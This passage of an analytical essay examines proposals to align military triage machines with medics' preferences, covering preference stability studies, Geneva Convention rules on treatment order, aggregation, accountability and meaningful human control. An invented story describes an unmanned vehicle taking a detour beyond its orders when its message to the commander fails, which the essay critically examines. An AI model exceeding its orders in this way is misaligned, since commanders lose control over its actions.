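The result also changed when participants chose which advisor, if any, they would consult about a new task, allow to draft a message for them to check, or allow to act on their behalf. Preferences shifted by about 13 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their reasons towards the one that also shared their decisions. That makes sense, because a person can ignore advice she disagrees with but may be unable to undo an action. But no advisor was clearly preferred for any of these roles. Among participants who would let an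 advisor act, each type received about a third of the choices.

This result may differ from the 85% majority in the military evaluation because the studies were designed differently. Participants in the online study had to choose an advisor for each new task without seeing what it would do, while ITM's participants had just read the machines' decisions. All three advisors in the online study also shared the participant's decisions, reasons or both. Park and colleagues did not include an advisor that shared neither, which would have been the nearest equivalent to ITM's misaligned machine.

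The study's clearest lesson for ITM is that people sometimes reject every advisor when they have the option. ITM's 85% leaves out anyone who would have chosen neither machine. Participants in the study rejected every advisor in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The six tasks were the same for consulting and acting, so the rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that people become more reluctant as a machine gains control. The tasks were hypothetical and none was a medical emergency, so the exact percentages may not apply to medics.

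People who held one value much more strongly than the other were also less willing to use any advisor. The third of people with the weakest preference between the competing values rejected every advisor in 5% of choices about consultation and 16% of choices about drafting. For the third with the strongest preference, the figures were 17% and 41%. Choices about acting showed no clear pattern. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a problem for the proposal. An operator with firm priorities should be the easiest to copy, but she may also be among the least willing to accept help from the copy.

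### Agreement and competence

A medic's trust in a machine that agrees with her is not evidence that it decides well. If she underestimates how quickly a certain kind of wound kills, a machine that makes the same mistake will seem sensible to her, and a more accurate one may seem reckless.

Interviews suggest that clinicians test a machine by whether its results match their own judgment. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, trust in a system that helps doctors rule out heart disease depended partly on whether its results matched clinicians' intuitions and patients' experience of their illness. This is understandable when clinicians have no other way to check the system. But the system can improve their decisions only when its results differ from their judgment, which is when they would trust it least.

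*Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish interview study with primary-care staff and patients, found that agreement was only one influence on trust. Trust also depended on whether patients gave the system accurate information and whether someone supervised their health and safety. These are better grounds for trust than agreement because they affect how likely the system is to be right and whether anyone will notice when it is wrong.

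Park and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An aligned machine might therefore make a medic more willing to delegate but less likely to catch its mistakes.

ITM responds, as far as its documents show, that competence is a separate requirement. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence". Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* similarly argues that accuracy alone is not enough when a decision involves trade-offs and incomplete information. On this view, developers must first ensure that a machine understands medicine, and alignment matters only for choices that medical knowledge does not settle.

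Some choices depend on priorities alone, such as whether to treat a comrade or a stranger first. A medic who has to delegate such a choice has good reason to prefer a machine that shares her priorities.

But the reply depends on somebody having tested competence, and McVay and colleagues report no measure of it. Their trust ratings can't substitute for one, because when a written scenario supplies the important facts, a machine has little opportunity to lose a medic's trust by misreading a patient. In the field, it would have to estimate many of those facts itself.

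A medic who chooses the machine that shares her priorities could choose the wrong one. In an invented example, she considers a missed emergency 10 times as bad as a needless treatment, so she wants to treat anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 9.1%. Machine A uses the same ratio but estimates every probability at half its true value, so it treats only people whose true chance is above 18.2%. Machine B estimates probabilities correctly but uses a ratio of 8, so it treats anyone above 11.1%, which is closer to her threshold.

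In a written test, a medic reads that a patient has a 10% chance of an emergency. Machine A treats him, as she would, and machine B waits. She would naturally prefer A.

Now the machines have to assess 100 real patients, each with a 12% chance of an emergency. Machine A estimates the chance at 6% and leaves them all untreated. It misses 12 emergencies, for a total harm of 120 by the medic's own weighting. Machine B treats them all, and its 88 needless treatments add up to a harm of 88. By the medic's standard, A would never do better than B for any patient. Both machines wait when the true chance is below 11.1% and treat when it is above 18.2%. Between those figures, only B treats, as the medic would want.

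The programme could test for this by varying competence and alignment separately. Medics would see four machines, one for each combination of accurate or inaccurate diagnosis and shared or opposed priorities. Some cases would show what later happened to the patients, so that the medics had a fair chance to notice the errors. The key choice would be between an accurate machine with different priorities and an inaccurate one with the medic's own. If most medics still chose the inaccurate machine, a commander could not rely on their trust when deciding which machine to use.

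## Are an operator's preferences stable enough to copy?

A medic who rejects a machine because its choices differ from hers may be inconsistent in her own choices. If she saw the same two casualties again next week, she might treat the other one first. Researchers need to know how often her choices change before they can say how well a machine copies her.

### The limit that inconsistency sets

Suppose a medic judges one difficult case many times, without remembering her earlier answers, and gives her usual answer 90% of the time. Two of her answers agree when both are the usual one (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are the other one (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so they agree 82% of the time. A machine that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time. To do better, it would have to predict when she will give the other answer.

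If *s* is the share of her answers that are the usual one, two askings agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)².

| Share of usual answers (best possible match) | Two askings agree |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 86% | 76% |
| 70% | 58% |

The rate at which a machine matches a person's choices therefore means little unless we also know how consistently the person makes them. A machine that matches 85% of a medic's choices is close to the best possible if she gives her usual answer 86% of the time, but poor if she gives it 99% of the time.

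A machine that also copied her variation, by giving the unusual answer at random one time in ten, would match her only 82% of the time. This is a drawback of copying the distributions that SoarTech stores. If the medic wavers at random, the machine matches her better by always giving her usual answer. If something about the case changes her answer, the machine needs that detail as input, and a distribution of scores doesn't include it.

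Inconsistency may also explain part of Kohane's poor results with language models. He marked each pair of patients as easy or hard, and GPT-4o's agreement with him, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32 on the easy pairs and 0.01 on the hard ones. If he would reverse many of his hard choices on another day, no model could have agreed with him closely on those pairs.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

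The best evidence on how often people repeat a choice comes from a moral decision that resembles triage. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

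The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people online and analysed the 52 who gave at least half of the answers. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterwards and weight. On three pairs with an obvious answer, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. They were less consistent on three contested pairs, but their own answers still varied far less than answers varied across the group.

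| Contested pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average share of a person's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 53% | 86% |
| 3 | 72% | 88% |

For the second pair, a machine that always gave the most popular answer would match 53% of the choices, while one that gave each person's usual answer would match about 86%. These people had personal preferences worth copying, though no copy could be exact.

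Averages hide large differences between participants. Some were perfectly consistent on a contested pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Careless clicking doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

The percentages slightly overstate how consistent people are, because one answer normally comes up more often by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would, on average, give their more common answer about 59% of the time over 20 askings and 66% over six.

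Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, typically about two days apart, and described each patient by eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, so those who remained may have been unusually conscientious.

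All of these participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices. Medics might be steadier because they can rely on training and protocols, or less steady because they notice more that could change a decision. A profile from a single session can't show which, and Cohn and colleagues list changes in decision-makers' profiles over time as a subject for future research.

### Changed values or noise?

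When a medic changes her answer, she may have changed her mind or merely wavered. A machine should follow a real change and ignore wavering, but it can't tell which has happened from two answers, so a third helps. Suppose she chose the first patient in March and the second in April. In May, she would normally choose the second again if she had changed her mind, but would probably return to the first if she had only wavered.

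In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming some people would save others, three times, six to eight days apart. According to a blog post about the study, *How Stable are Moral Judgments* (2022), changes between the first two rounds tended not to last into the third. People who scored high on tests of reflective thinking were no more or less likely to change their judgments. Most of the changes therefore look like wavering rather than reconsideration.

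The kidney data suggest the same, though less clearly. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and checked how often a person's models agreed. If people only wavered, models from sessions a week apart should agree as often as models from sessions two days apart, but if their values were changing, agreement should fall with time. Agreement did fall, but its correlation with time was only −0.12, which suggests little drift over a week or so. However, it is not evidence of how well a year-old profile would match a medic who has been through a battle since.

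Fitting a model can also make a person's stable preferences look changeable. Boerstler and colleagues found that models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of simulated participants who followed fixed rules without mistakes still agreed on only 89%, so about half of the apparent change came from estimating a person's rules from 60 answers. Models of different people agreed on 73%, only about seven points less than models of the same person. But the researchers trained the models for that comparison between people on all of each person's sessions, which reduced the error, so the true gap is probably wider.

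The form of the model may also make preferences look less stable than they are. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reanalyses the same choices with a model that includes rules of thumb people said they used. If someone ignores drinking unless it is heavy, and a model counts every drink equally, the model's estimate of how much she cares about drinking will keep changing even though her rule does not.

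Keswani and colleagues found that some people's choices changed in a pattern, but the pattern had more than one possible explanation, and each explanation implies a different target for the machine.

| What the person does | Possible reason | What the machine should copy |
|---|---|---|
| Considers fewer features in later sessions | She is tired | The choices she made while weighing everything |
| Considers fewer features in later sessions | She has worked out what matters to her | Her later choices |
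| Weighs many features throughout and answers inconsistently | Her preferences are still forming | Nothing yet, until she has seen more cases |
| Weighs many features throughout and answers inconsistently | She thinks each case through afresh | Her current preferences, once she has seen where she contradicts herself |

Researchers cannot tell from people's choices alone whether they reflect tiredness or a settled view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also have to collect people's reasons. This could be as simple as showing an operator two of her conflicting answers and asking whether she had changed her mind.

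People who answered less consistently were harder to predict. With one common method, the model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors also increased with the number of questions between the training data and the test; this held for three of the four sessions used for training. A machine that copied someone in this group would need fresh answers regularly, and would still match her less well than it would a more consistent colleague.

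The way researchers ask can change the answer too. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 people in which the ranking of two actions could reverse between methods of asking that should have been equivalent. A medic might rate one plan as more acceptable when she sees each plan alone, but choose the other when she sees both together. Asking her the same way every time would produce a stable profile and hide the reversal.

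### What pressure could do

The participants in the kidney study answered at their own pace. Smith and colleagues note that a hospital near the 2017 Las Vegas shooting received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. If pressure on that scale changes what a medic prefers, a profile recorded in calm conditions could be stable and still not match the medic's preferences in an emergency.

Pressure could make an operator less consistent, or it could change her priorities. We can distinguish these effects with the logit model used to recover a language model's cost ratio. In this invented example, a medic's choices when calm fit a ratio of 5, so she is equally likely to treat or not treat a patient when the chance of an emergency is 16.7%. The table shows how often she would treat a patient.

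| Chance of an emergency | Calm, ratio 5 | Less consistent, still ratio 5 | Changed priorities, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 4% | 17% | 60% |
| 16.7% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

Pressure might make a medic less consistent, or it might make her more cautious by changing the ratio she applies. She would treat more low-risk patients in both cases, so a researcher who tested only those patients might conclude that she had become more cautious when she had only become inconsistent. Testing high-risk patients would show the difference, because an inconsistent medic misses some of them. If pressure only makes her inconsistent, a machine that applies the ratio she uses when calm will follow her priorities better than she can. If pressure changes the ratio, someone has to decide which ratio the machine should use.

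Smith and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Lowell and SoarTech, studied triage decisions of this kind but did not vary the pressure. In their pilot, 263 civilians without medical training chose between casualties, then rated a machine that made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The researchers also varied whether the machine's explanations were displayed by default, hidden behind a button or absent. They recommend repeating the work in military exercises and emergency drills to test whether the results hold under time pressure and with scarce resources.

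The pilot also depends on stable preferences. A machine counted as aligned if its choice in the second case matched the participant's choice in the first. If one in seven participants would have decided the second case differently, one in seven "aligned" machines would actually disagree with the person rating it, and one in seven "misaligned" machines would agree. The measured difference in trust would shrink to five-sevenths of its true size, so unstable preferences can make alignment look less important to people than it is.

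SoarTech's triage scenarios put participants under time pressure, but Cohn and colleagues describe no comparison with untimed answers. Response times from the kidney studies can't replace that comparison. On one contested pair, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People probably took longer because they found the choice hard, and a deadline would cut those decisions short, so the times don't show that a deadline would make people more consistent.

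A direct test would give medics the same cases three times, twice without a time limit and once with one. If their two unhurried sets of answers agreed 82% of the time, and hurried and unhurried answers agreed 70% of the time, time pressure would account for the extra 12 points of disagreement. Without the second unhurried session, researchers might attribute all 30 points of disagreement to time pressure. The medics could then repeat the test after a night without sleep, or while listening to a radio, to measure the effects of fatigue and mental load.

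### Can a fixed priority produce changing choices?

A person's answers can vary even when the priorities behind them are stable. In the Bradley-Terry model, which both kidney studies use, a person gives each patient a priority score, and the chance that she picks the higher-scoring patient is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the difference between the scores. A difference of 4.6 gives 99% and a difference of 1.8 gives 86%. Someone with fixed priorities would therefore be almost perfectly consistent on a clear choice but noticeably inconsistent on a close one.

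Keswani and colleagues' data support this account. The researchers estimated each person's weights from pairs that appeared only once, then used those weights to predict which repeated pairs that person would find close. People wavered more on the pairs predicted to be close. If they had been inventing their priorities each time, their answers to the unrepeated pairs should not have predicted which repeated pairs they would waver on.

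On this account, a machine mostly fails to match its operator when she has little preference between the options, so the mismatch matters little by her own standards. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients do care which option is chosen. Close choices also show the most about where her preference switches from one option to the other, so the most useful answers for building a profile are among the least reliable.

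SoarTech makes the stronger claim that the attribute stays fixed even when a medic switches from treating the patients with the best chances to treating the critical ones. Cohn and colleagues call this invariance.

To test whether this is a real trait or an explanation fitted afterwards, researchers would have to predict the switch. A medic who wants to save the most lives should turn to a critical patient once nobody still waiting would benefit more from her time. If she turns to him while three easily saved patients are bleeding, saving the most lives does not explain her choice. Researchers could estimate her switching point from half of her scenarios, write down their predictions for the other half, and compare their accuracy with how often she makes the same choice when a scenario is repeated. They should also try a colleague's profile on the same cases. If it predicts her choices just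 as well, her profile describes medics in general.

The most relevant evidence for stable attributes comes from In the Moment's virtual-reality exercise. McVay and colleagues report that the written assessment predicted participants' treatment order, their evacuations and the priority tag they gave each casualty. The slides also list effects of "proximity" and of a threat introduced during the exercise. Participants could not have produced these results just by repeating remembered answers, as they might on a second questionnaire.

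It is still only moderate evidence. The slides give no effect sizes, no sample size for this exercise, and no interval between the assessment and the virtual scene. If participants did both on the same day, the result shows that a preference carries over from one setting to another, but not that it lasts. The slides also omit how many predictions failed. Four attributes and at least five kinds of behaviour make at least 20 possible links, and at least one would be expected to reach the usual standard of statistical significance by chance. The British trial measured medics both at a desk and in virtual reality, so its results could be a useful check.

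### Copying the calm operator or the pressured one

A medic might say at her desk that she would ignore which unit a casualty belongs to, but run to her friends first in a realistic exercise. If she does this every time, averaging her responses won't remove the discrepancy. The machine has to follow either what she does under pressure or what she endorses when calm.

The argument for copying the medic's calm preference is that the machine can apply in an emergency what she worked out last month, when she had time to think. The machine does not get frightened or tired, so copying the effects of fear and fatigue would throw away one of its advantages. The medic will also be calm when she has to explain the decision to a patient's family. Keswani and colleagues similarly argue that a designer could reasonably ignore the simplified choices participants made when tired and copy those they made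 while considering all the information. They add that people should trust a machine more if it follows the preference they think is right.

On the other side, a medic answering at a desk does not have to act on her answer. She may say she would leave a dying friend because she thinks a good medic would, without knowing what it is like to do it. Her choice in the exercise may express a sincere loyalty that her desk answer left out. Her team may also rely on what she actually does. If they have trained with her for a year and expect her to go to the worst injured first, a machine that follows her more considered view could send help where nobody is ready for it. SoarTech's use of time pressure is closer to this side, since DARPA wanted the scenarios to prompt the same thinking as a real emergency.

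Separating the effect of pressure on the situation from its effect on the person resolves much of the conflict. With thirty casualties, a needless treatment takes minutes from someone else, so a medic is right to treat fewer doubtful cases than she would on a quiet day. The machine should copy that adjustment. It has no such reason to copy a choice she made only because one man was screaming louder than the others. Researchers can measure how the situation changes her choices, without the effect of pressure on her, by giving her plenty of time to decide what a medic with thirty casualties and ninety seconds should do.

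This will not settle every case, because some things may be clear to her only under pressure. So she should also go through the exercise, then review the choices that differed from her desk answers. The machine should keep the calm preference if she says, "I panicked," and adopt the new one if she says, "I hadn't realised how much that mattered." The calm operator makes the final decision, which is reasonable because she authorises the machine, but only after seeing what she does under pressure. She should review the same choices again some weeks later. If her verdict keeps changing, she has no settled preference for the machine to copy on that point.

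## Whose preferences should the machine follow, and which should it refuse?

A medic's preference can stay the same over time and still be unfit for a machine to copy. In the Moment (ITM) measures how far medics favour their own unit (affiliation focus) and how far they favour patients who are not to blame (merit focus). In the earlier crash example, the distance formula chose an innocent stranger over the soldier from the medic's unit who had caused the crash. The formula did not include either man's injuries, so it would have chosen the stranger even if he had a broken wrist and the soldier was bleeding to death.

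If the crash happens in a war and the stranger is an enemy driver, the Geneva Conventions rule out ranking the two men by unit or by blame, whichever man the machine chooses.

### What the Geneva rule allows

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also forbids treating patients worse because of their sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. Earlier versions ruled out only distinctions by nationality, and the drafters lengthened the list because of what happened in the Second World War. An army may still treat some patients more favourably, for example by giving extra heating to a prisoner used to a tropical climate, but it may not treat them sooner for such reasons.

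If wounded soldiers from both sides overwhelm a field hospital, its doctors must first treat the patients whom delay could kill or harm, whichever army they belong to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the same rule in its legal casebook and notes that a later treaty, Protocol I, extends the protection to wounded civilians. The ICRC's *Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces* points out that the legal definition of the wounded doesn't mention nationality or allegiance. Wounded people lose this protection only if they go on fighting.

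Applied to the priorities that researchers have measured, the rule gives these results.

| Measured priority | May a machine use it to set the order of treatment? |
|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | No. Belonging to a unit is not a medical reason |
| Merit focus | No. Nor is blame, even for the crash that caused the injuries |
| Mission | No, if it means treating first the men who can soon fight again |
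| Denial | Only on medical grounds. The article forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without care |
| Quality of life | In part. It may count that delay would cost a man his leg, but not that he was already disabled |
| Lives saved | Largely, because it depends on who will die without treatment and who will live with it |
| Cost ratio | Yes, if the ratio is the same for every patient |

A lawyer could dispute the rows on quality of life and lives saved, since the drafters never considered them. In a mass-casualty event, military medics give priority to patients who will benefit from simple treatment, whereas in a smaller incident they treat the worst injured first. Both rules rest on medical grounds, but a medic who leaves a dying man in order to save two others is relying on a broad reading of "urgent".

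This rule mostly does not cover a medic's preferences about her own safety or about whether to search or stay, because they determine where she goes rather than which of her patients comes first.

A machine can also discriminate without using either of the forbidden attributes. Suppose a medic considers a missed emergency 10 times as bad as a needless treatment when the patient is one of her own soldiers, but only 3 times as bad when he is a prisoner. Her machine would treat soldiers whose chance of an emergency is above 9.1% and prisoners whose chance is above 25%. If a soldier and a prisoner each had a 12% chance, it would treat the soldier but not the prisoner. Her profile might show nothing wrong, because the bias is in the ratio she uses to weigh missed emergencies against needless treatments.

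Testers can check whether a machine favours one side by swapping the patients' uniforms in a written triage case and keeping the injuries the same. If the order of treatment changes, the machine is using something other than medical need. The same test would catch a language model that favours one side without being told to, but testers would have to repeat it many times because a model's answers vary.

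When two patients are equally urgent, one still has to come first. Using loyalty to break the tie would give a comrade priority for a reason that isn't medical, even if it seems harmless. The machine could take the nearest patient or draw lots instead.

### Measuring preferences that no machine may apply

ITM measures affiliation and merit, even though a lawful machine can't use them, because nobody knows which characteristics people look for in someone who will decide for them. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), a podcast episode with the programme's researchers, asks whether it matters that a machine reflects trustworthy people's preferences, morals and ethics, and if so, which characteristics matter most. To answer that, researchers have to include some characteristics that they may later reject.

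Another reason to measure loyalty is that ignoring it can distort researchers' other measurements. If the comrades in a set of scenarios happen to have survivable wounds, a medic who always treats comrades first will score high on lives saved, and her machine will then apply a priority she doesn't have. Measuring loyalty also lets an army tell a medic about a bias she hasn't noticed, or find one in a machine before using it.

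The danger is that researchers who can measure a preference can also build a machine that applies it. ITM's evaluation team has tested such machines for affiliation and merit, two of the four attributes used in the trial that produced the 85% majority for the aligned machine. If engineers removed these two attributes to make the machine lawful, it would match its operator less closely, especially if she was strongly loyal to her unit. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with the lawful version to learn whether medics still preferred it.

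### The operator or a respected expert

Even after unlawful preferences are excluded, conscientious medics differ on many choices, and someone's priorities have to settle them. The operator has a strong claim because she has to answer for the result, and few people would accept the blame for choices that followed a stranger's priorities. DARPA cites this responsibility in arguing for tuning a machine to the commander of a combat hospital, who it expects would be responsible for the machine's decisions as well as her staff's.

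But the patients never chose the commander. The same injuries might get a man treated under one commander and leave him waiting under another with a lower cost ratio. Doctors already differ in this way, but a commander normally makes only some of the decisions, and her colleagues' judgement offsets her own. The machine could apply her ratio to every patient in the building.

A soldier with little medical training has less reason to want a machine to copy his priorities, since he may never have thought about the choices he faces. Under DARPA's plan for small units, the machine would instead apply the judgement of experienced medics, which would also become the standard for machines throughout the armed forces.

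This plan is weak because skill in treating wounds doesn't make anyone an authority on whose life to risk for whom. DARPA expected the evaluation team to provide a pool of perhaps three to five experts. If those experts shared an unusual preference, every unit would apply it, whereas one surgeon's quirks affect only her own patients. Whoever selects the experts also strongly influences the priorities, since an official who wants a cautious machine can get one by choosing cautious medics.

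### The institution or an aggregate

An army or a hospital can set the priorities itself and write them into its doctrine. It can publish them, apply them equally to every patient and revise them after criticism, none of which is easy with a profile of one surgeon's preferences. DARPA describes self-driving cars as a working example of values set by someone other than the user. Developers can decide how bad each risk is and build those judgments into the simulation that trains the car, so the driver has no say.

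DARPA rejects this approach for military use. The rules of the road hardly change from day to day, but rules of engagement and a commander's intent differ between missions and can change during one. Car insurance may also compensate for some cases where the car's choice differs from the driver's, but the armed forces have no equivalent.

This is a good argument against fixing a value during training, but not against doctrine that sets a range. A hospital could publish a rule that a missed emergency counts as 5 to 10 times as bad as a needless treatment, and let each commander choose a ratio within those limits. Commanders would then disagree only about a narrow band of patients. For such ratios, a range seems better than leaving the whole choice to either the commander or the institution.

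An aggregate of many people's preferences has the best claim to fairness, because soldiers who may end up on the stretcher have as much at stake as the surgeons. It would also reduce the influence of any one person's quirks.

DARPA's reference distribution is the nearest thing to an aggregate in ITM. It records how common each combination of attributes is within a group of trusted decision-makers. The group consists of experts rather than the public, and its members don't have to agree. A machine scores well if its attributes are common among them.

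A distribution also doesn't determine what the machine should do when the group is split. Suppose half the experts always go to the worst injured and the other half to the patients who are easiest to save. The machine could follow one half, or alternate between them and treat similar patients differently. It could also take a middle course that none of the experts would choose. DARPA left this problem to its applicants, asking how their alignment scores would handle a distribution with more than one peak.

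### When a majority has no ranking

Voting can fail to resolve conflicting preferences even when every voter is consistent. In this invented example, three surgeons rank three casualties, all for medical reasons.

| Surgeon's main concern | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will die soonest | A | B | C |
| Who is most likely to survive | B | C | A |
| Who will lose most function through delay | C | A | B |

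Two of the three surgeons would treat A before B, two would treat B before C, and two would treat C before A. This is a majority cycle, in which no order satisfies every majority. Whichever patient the machine treats first, two of the surgeons would rather have started with someone else.

The machine could compare two patients and then compare the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C, so C gets treated first. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A and C, the final winner is B. The engineer who sets the order of comparisons has decided who gets treated first, perhaps without knowing it. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help, because each patient gets three points.

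If three people ranked three patients at random, a cycle would occur about one time in 18. Surgeons share their training, so their rankings should agree more than random ones and produce fewer cycles. With thirty casualties, though, there are far more sets of three in which a cycle could appear.

Cycles don't arise if the group votes on a single number and each member prefers values closer to her own. Suppose three surgeons favour cost ratios of 5, 8 and 20. The middle value, 8, beats any other ratio in a vote, because at least two of the three prefer it. The middle value is also hard to manipulate. If the third surgeon claims to want 200 instead of 20, it is still 8, while the average rises from 11 to 71. At a ratio of 71, the machine would treat anyone with more than a 1.4% chance of an emergency.

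A group can therefore agree on a cost ratio more safely than on a ranking of patients. The machine can then calculate the ranking from each patient's condition. This works only for priorities that fit on one scale, and a choice between saving a life and saving two limbs may not fit.

### Who answers for the decision?

Suppose the machine treats one casualty first and another dies, and a review finds that the medic would have made the same choice. The decision still was not hers, because predicting what someone would do is not the same as her doing it. Similarly, if a colleague forges her signature on an order that she would have signed, he still issued it.

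The medic is responsible for letting the machine act. If she knew what priorities it would apply, and tests had shown that it applied them faithfully, she shares responsibility for those priorities with whoever approved them. She is less clearly responsible if the machine followed her priorities but badly underestimated the chance of bleeding. The people who built and tested it would then be mainly at fault, unless they had warned her that it made such errors.

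Closely matching the operator's preferences does not excuse an unlawful choice. If a medic would have treated her own comrade before a more urgent enemy patient, a machine that does so on her behalf still breaks the rule on treatment order. Whoever left that preference in the machine would also have to explain why.

Some philosophers and lawyers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reply in *Meaningful Human Command* that people make a series of decisions before any such system goes into use, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That is true, but a long chain can leave each person with only a small part of the blame, for example when the designer did not foresee the case and the commander did not understand the design.

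### Meaningful human control

The usual proposal for preventing such a gap is meaningful human control. It has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier work:

- Operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions about using the system.
- They can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening.
- Designers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably and reliably.
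- A framework of accountability covers its whole life, from design to retirement.

A machine that applies the medic's priorities can meet three of these requirements. The requirement that she have time to intervene is harder to meet, because the machine is meant to act when she has none. If that requirement applies to every decision, the whole proposal is incompatible with meaningful human control. If it is enough for her to set the priorities, limit the machine to certain tasks and be able to switch it off, the proposal could be compatible. The disagreement is partly about which decisions a person has to control.

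Hepworth and colleagues consider the concept too restrictive for war. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that was the reason for using the machine. They also report that the international group of government experts on autonomous weapons has switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### The machine as a subordinate

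Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, meaningful human command, which treats the machine as a subordinate under orders. It builds on mission command, a practice that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result she wants and the limits on what her subordinates may do, and they work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would have a machine operate within a commander's intent in the same way.

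An invented story about an unmanned ground vehicle illustrates the idea. A soldier needs surgery at once, but enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The vehicle offers the commander three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit, the slowest is well hidden but steep, and the third runs partly under trees. He picks the third and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify him and make a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey.

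On the way, the vehicle raises too much dust and slows down, which adds 2% to 3%. Then it reaches a fallen tree. The only suitable detour adds 7%, and the vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the message reaches him.

The order covered the delay but not the broken link. The vehicle also needed a figure for how much delay the commander would accept in return for staying hidden. Orders rarely include such a figure, but it could be elicited from the commander. Measured preferences could then help a machine serve its commander better within the limits of its orders.

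The story is weak evidence that machines can do this, because its authors chose the ending. They still use it to revise a 2020 assessment, which answered "yes and no" to whether machines could work with a commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They answer yes to all three, but limit initiative to set bounds. A harder test would be a detour that added 40%, or one after which the soldier died. The commander might then say that the vehicle had exceeded its orders, but no one could discipline it for doing so.

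Hepworth and colleagues are also unclear about who is accountable. They write that humans retain accountability throughout, but also place it with the military unit as a whole, through its shared controls and norms. A unit can change its training after a failure, but a court that suspects a war crime usually has to establish what a particular person knew and did.

An earlier version of the idea is closer to measuring priorities in advance. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Devitt introduced the term in 2023 and proposed "advance control directives", which set out the actions an autonomous system may take in a range of situations. She modeled them on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment she wants in case she later cannot speak for herself. Unlike a patient deciding about her own body, a commander who writes a directive is deciding what happens to other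 people, so the commander's consent is not enough to justify it.

### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require meaningful human control or a person's approval for each attack. It does set up reviews by senior officials, and it requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

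This is closer to command than to continuous control. So is the rule that a weapon must stop or seek further input if it can't stay within its commander's limits. The directive doesn't require anyone to measure the operator's priorities or show that the weapon applies them. A developer could therefore satisfy the directive with a machine that weighs harms quite differently from the officer using it, as long as the machine stays within her limits.

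The directive is a departmental policy, so the Pentagon can replace it without a vote in Congress, as it did with the previous edition in 2023. In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues still described the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as the one people cite most often.

Its reviews apply only to weapons. The unarmed vehicle in the story would be exempt, even though its choice of route could kill the man on board. A machine that decides which of thirty casualties a medic treats first would also be exempt. Article 12 would still apply to the medic and her army, whatever tools they use.

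## How close must the match be before the decision is handed over?

The Pentagon's directive sets no standard for how closely a machine must match its operator, so whoever deploys one has to decide when the match is good enough. That decision depends partly on how much harm waiting for the operator would do, so medical staff's willingness to delegate to an aligned machine doesn't settle it.

### Waiting or risking a mismatch

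Suppose an intruder is copying a company's payroll records at 0.2% per second. If we count the loss of all the records as 1, each second of copying adds 0.002 to the loss. The operator needs 90 seconds to read the alert and choose a response, so waiting for her adds 0.18.

A defence program can respond at once, but 15% of the time it does something she wouldn't have chosen, such as shutting down the payroll service on payday. By her own values, each of these departures is an average loss of 0.5, so letting the program decide has an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. That is less than half the loss from waiting, so she should hand the decision over.

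With these figures, handing over the decision is better as long as the program would choose differently from her less than 36% of the time. But if she could answer within 37 seconds, she should keep the decision even if the program would differ from her only 15% of the time.

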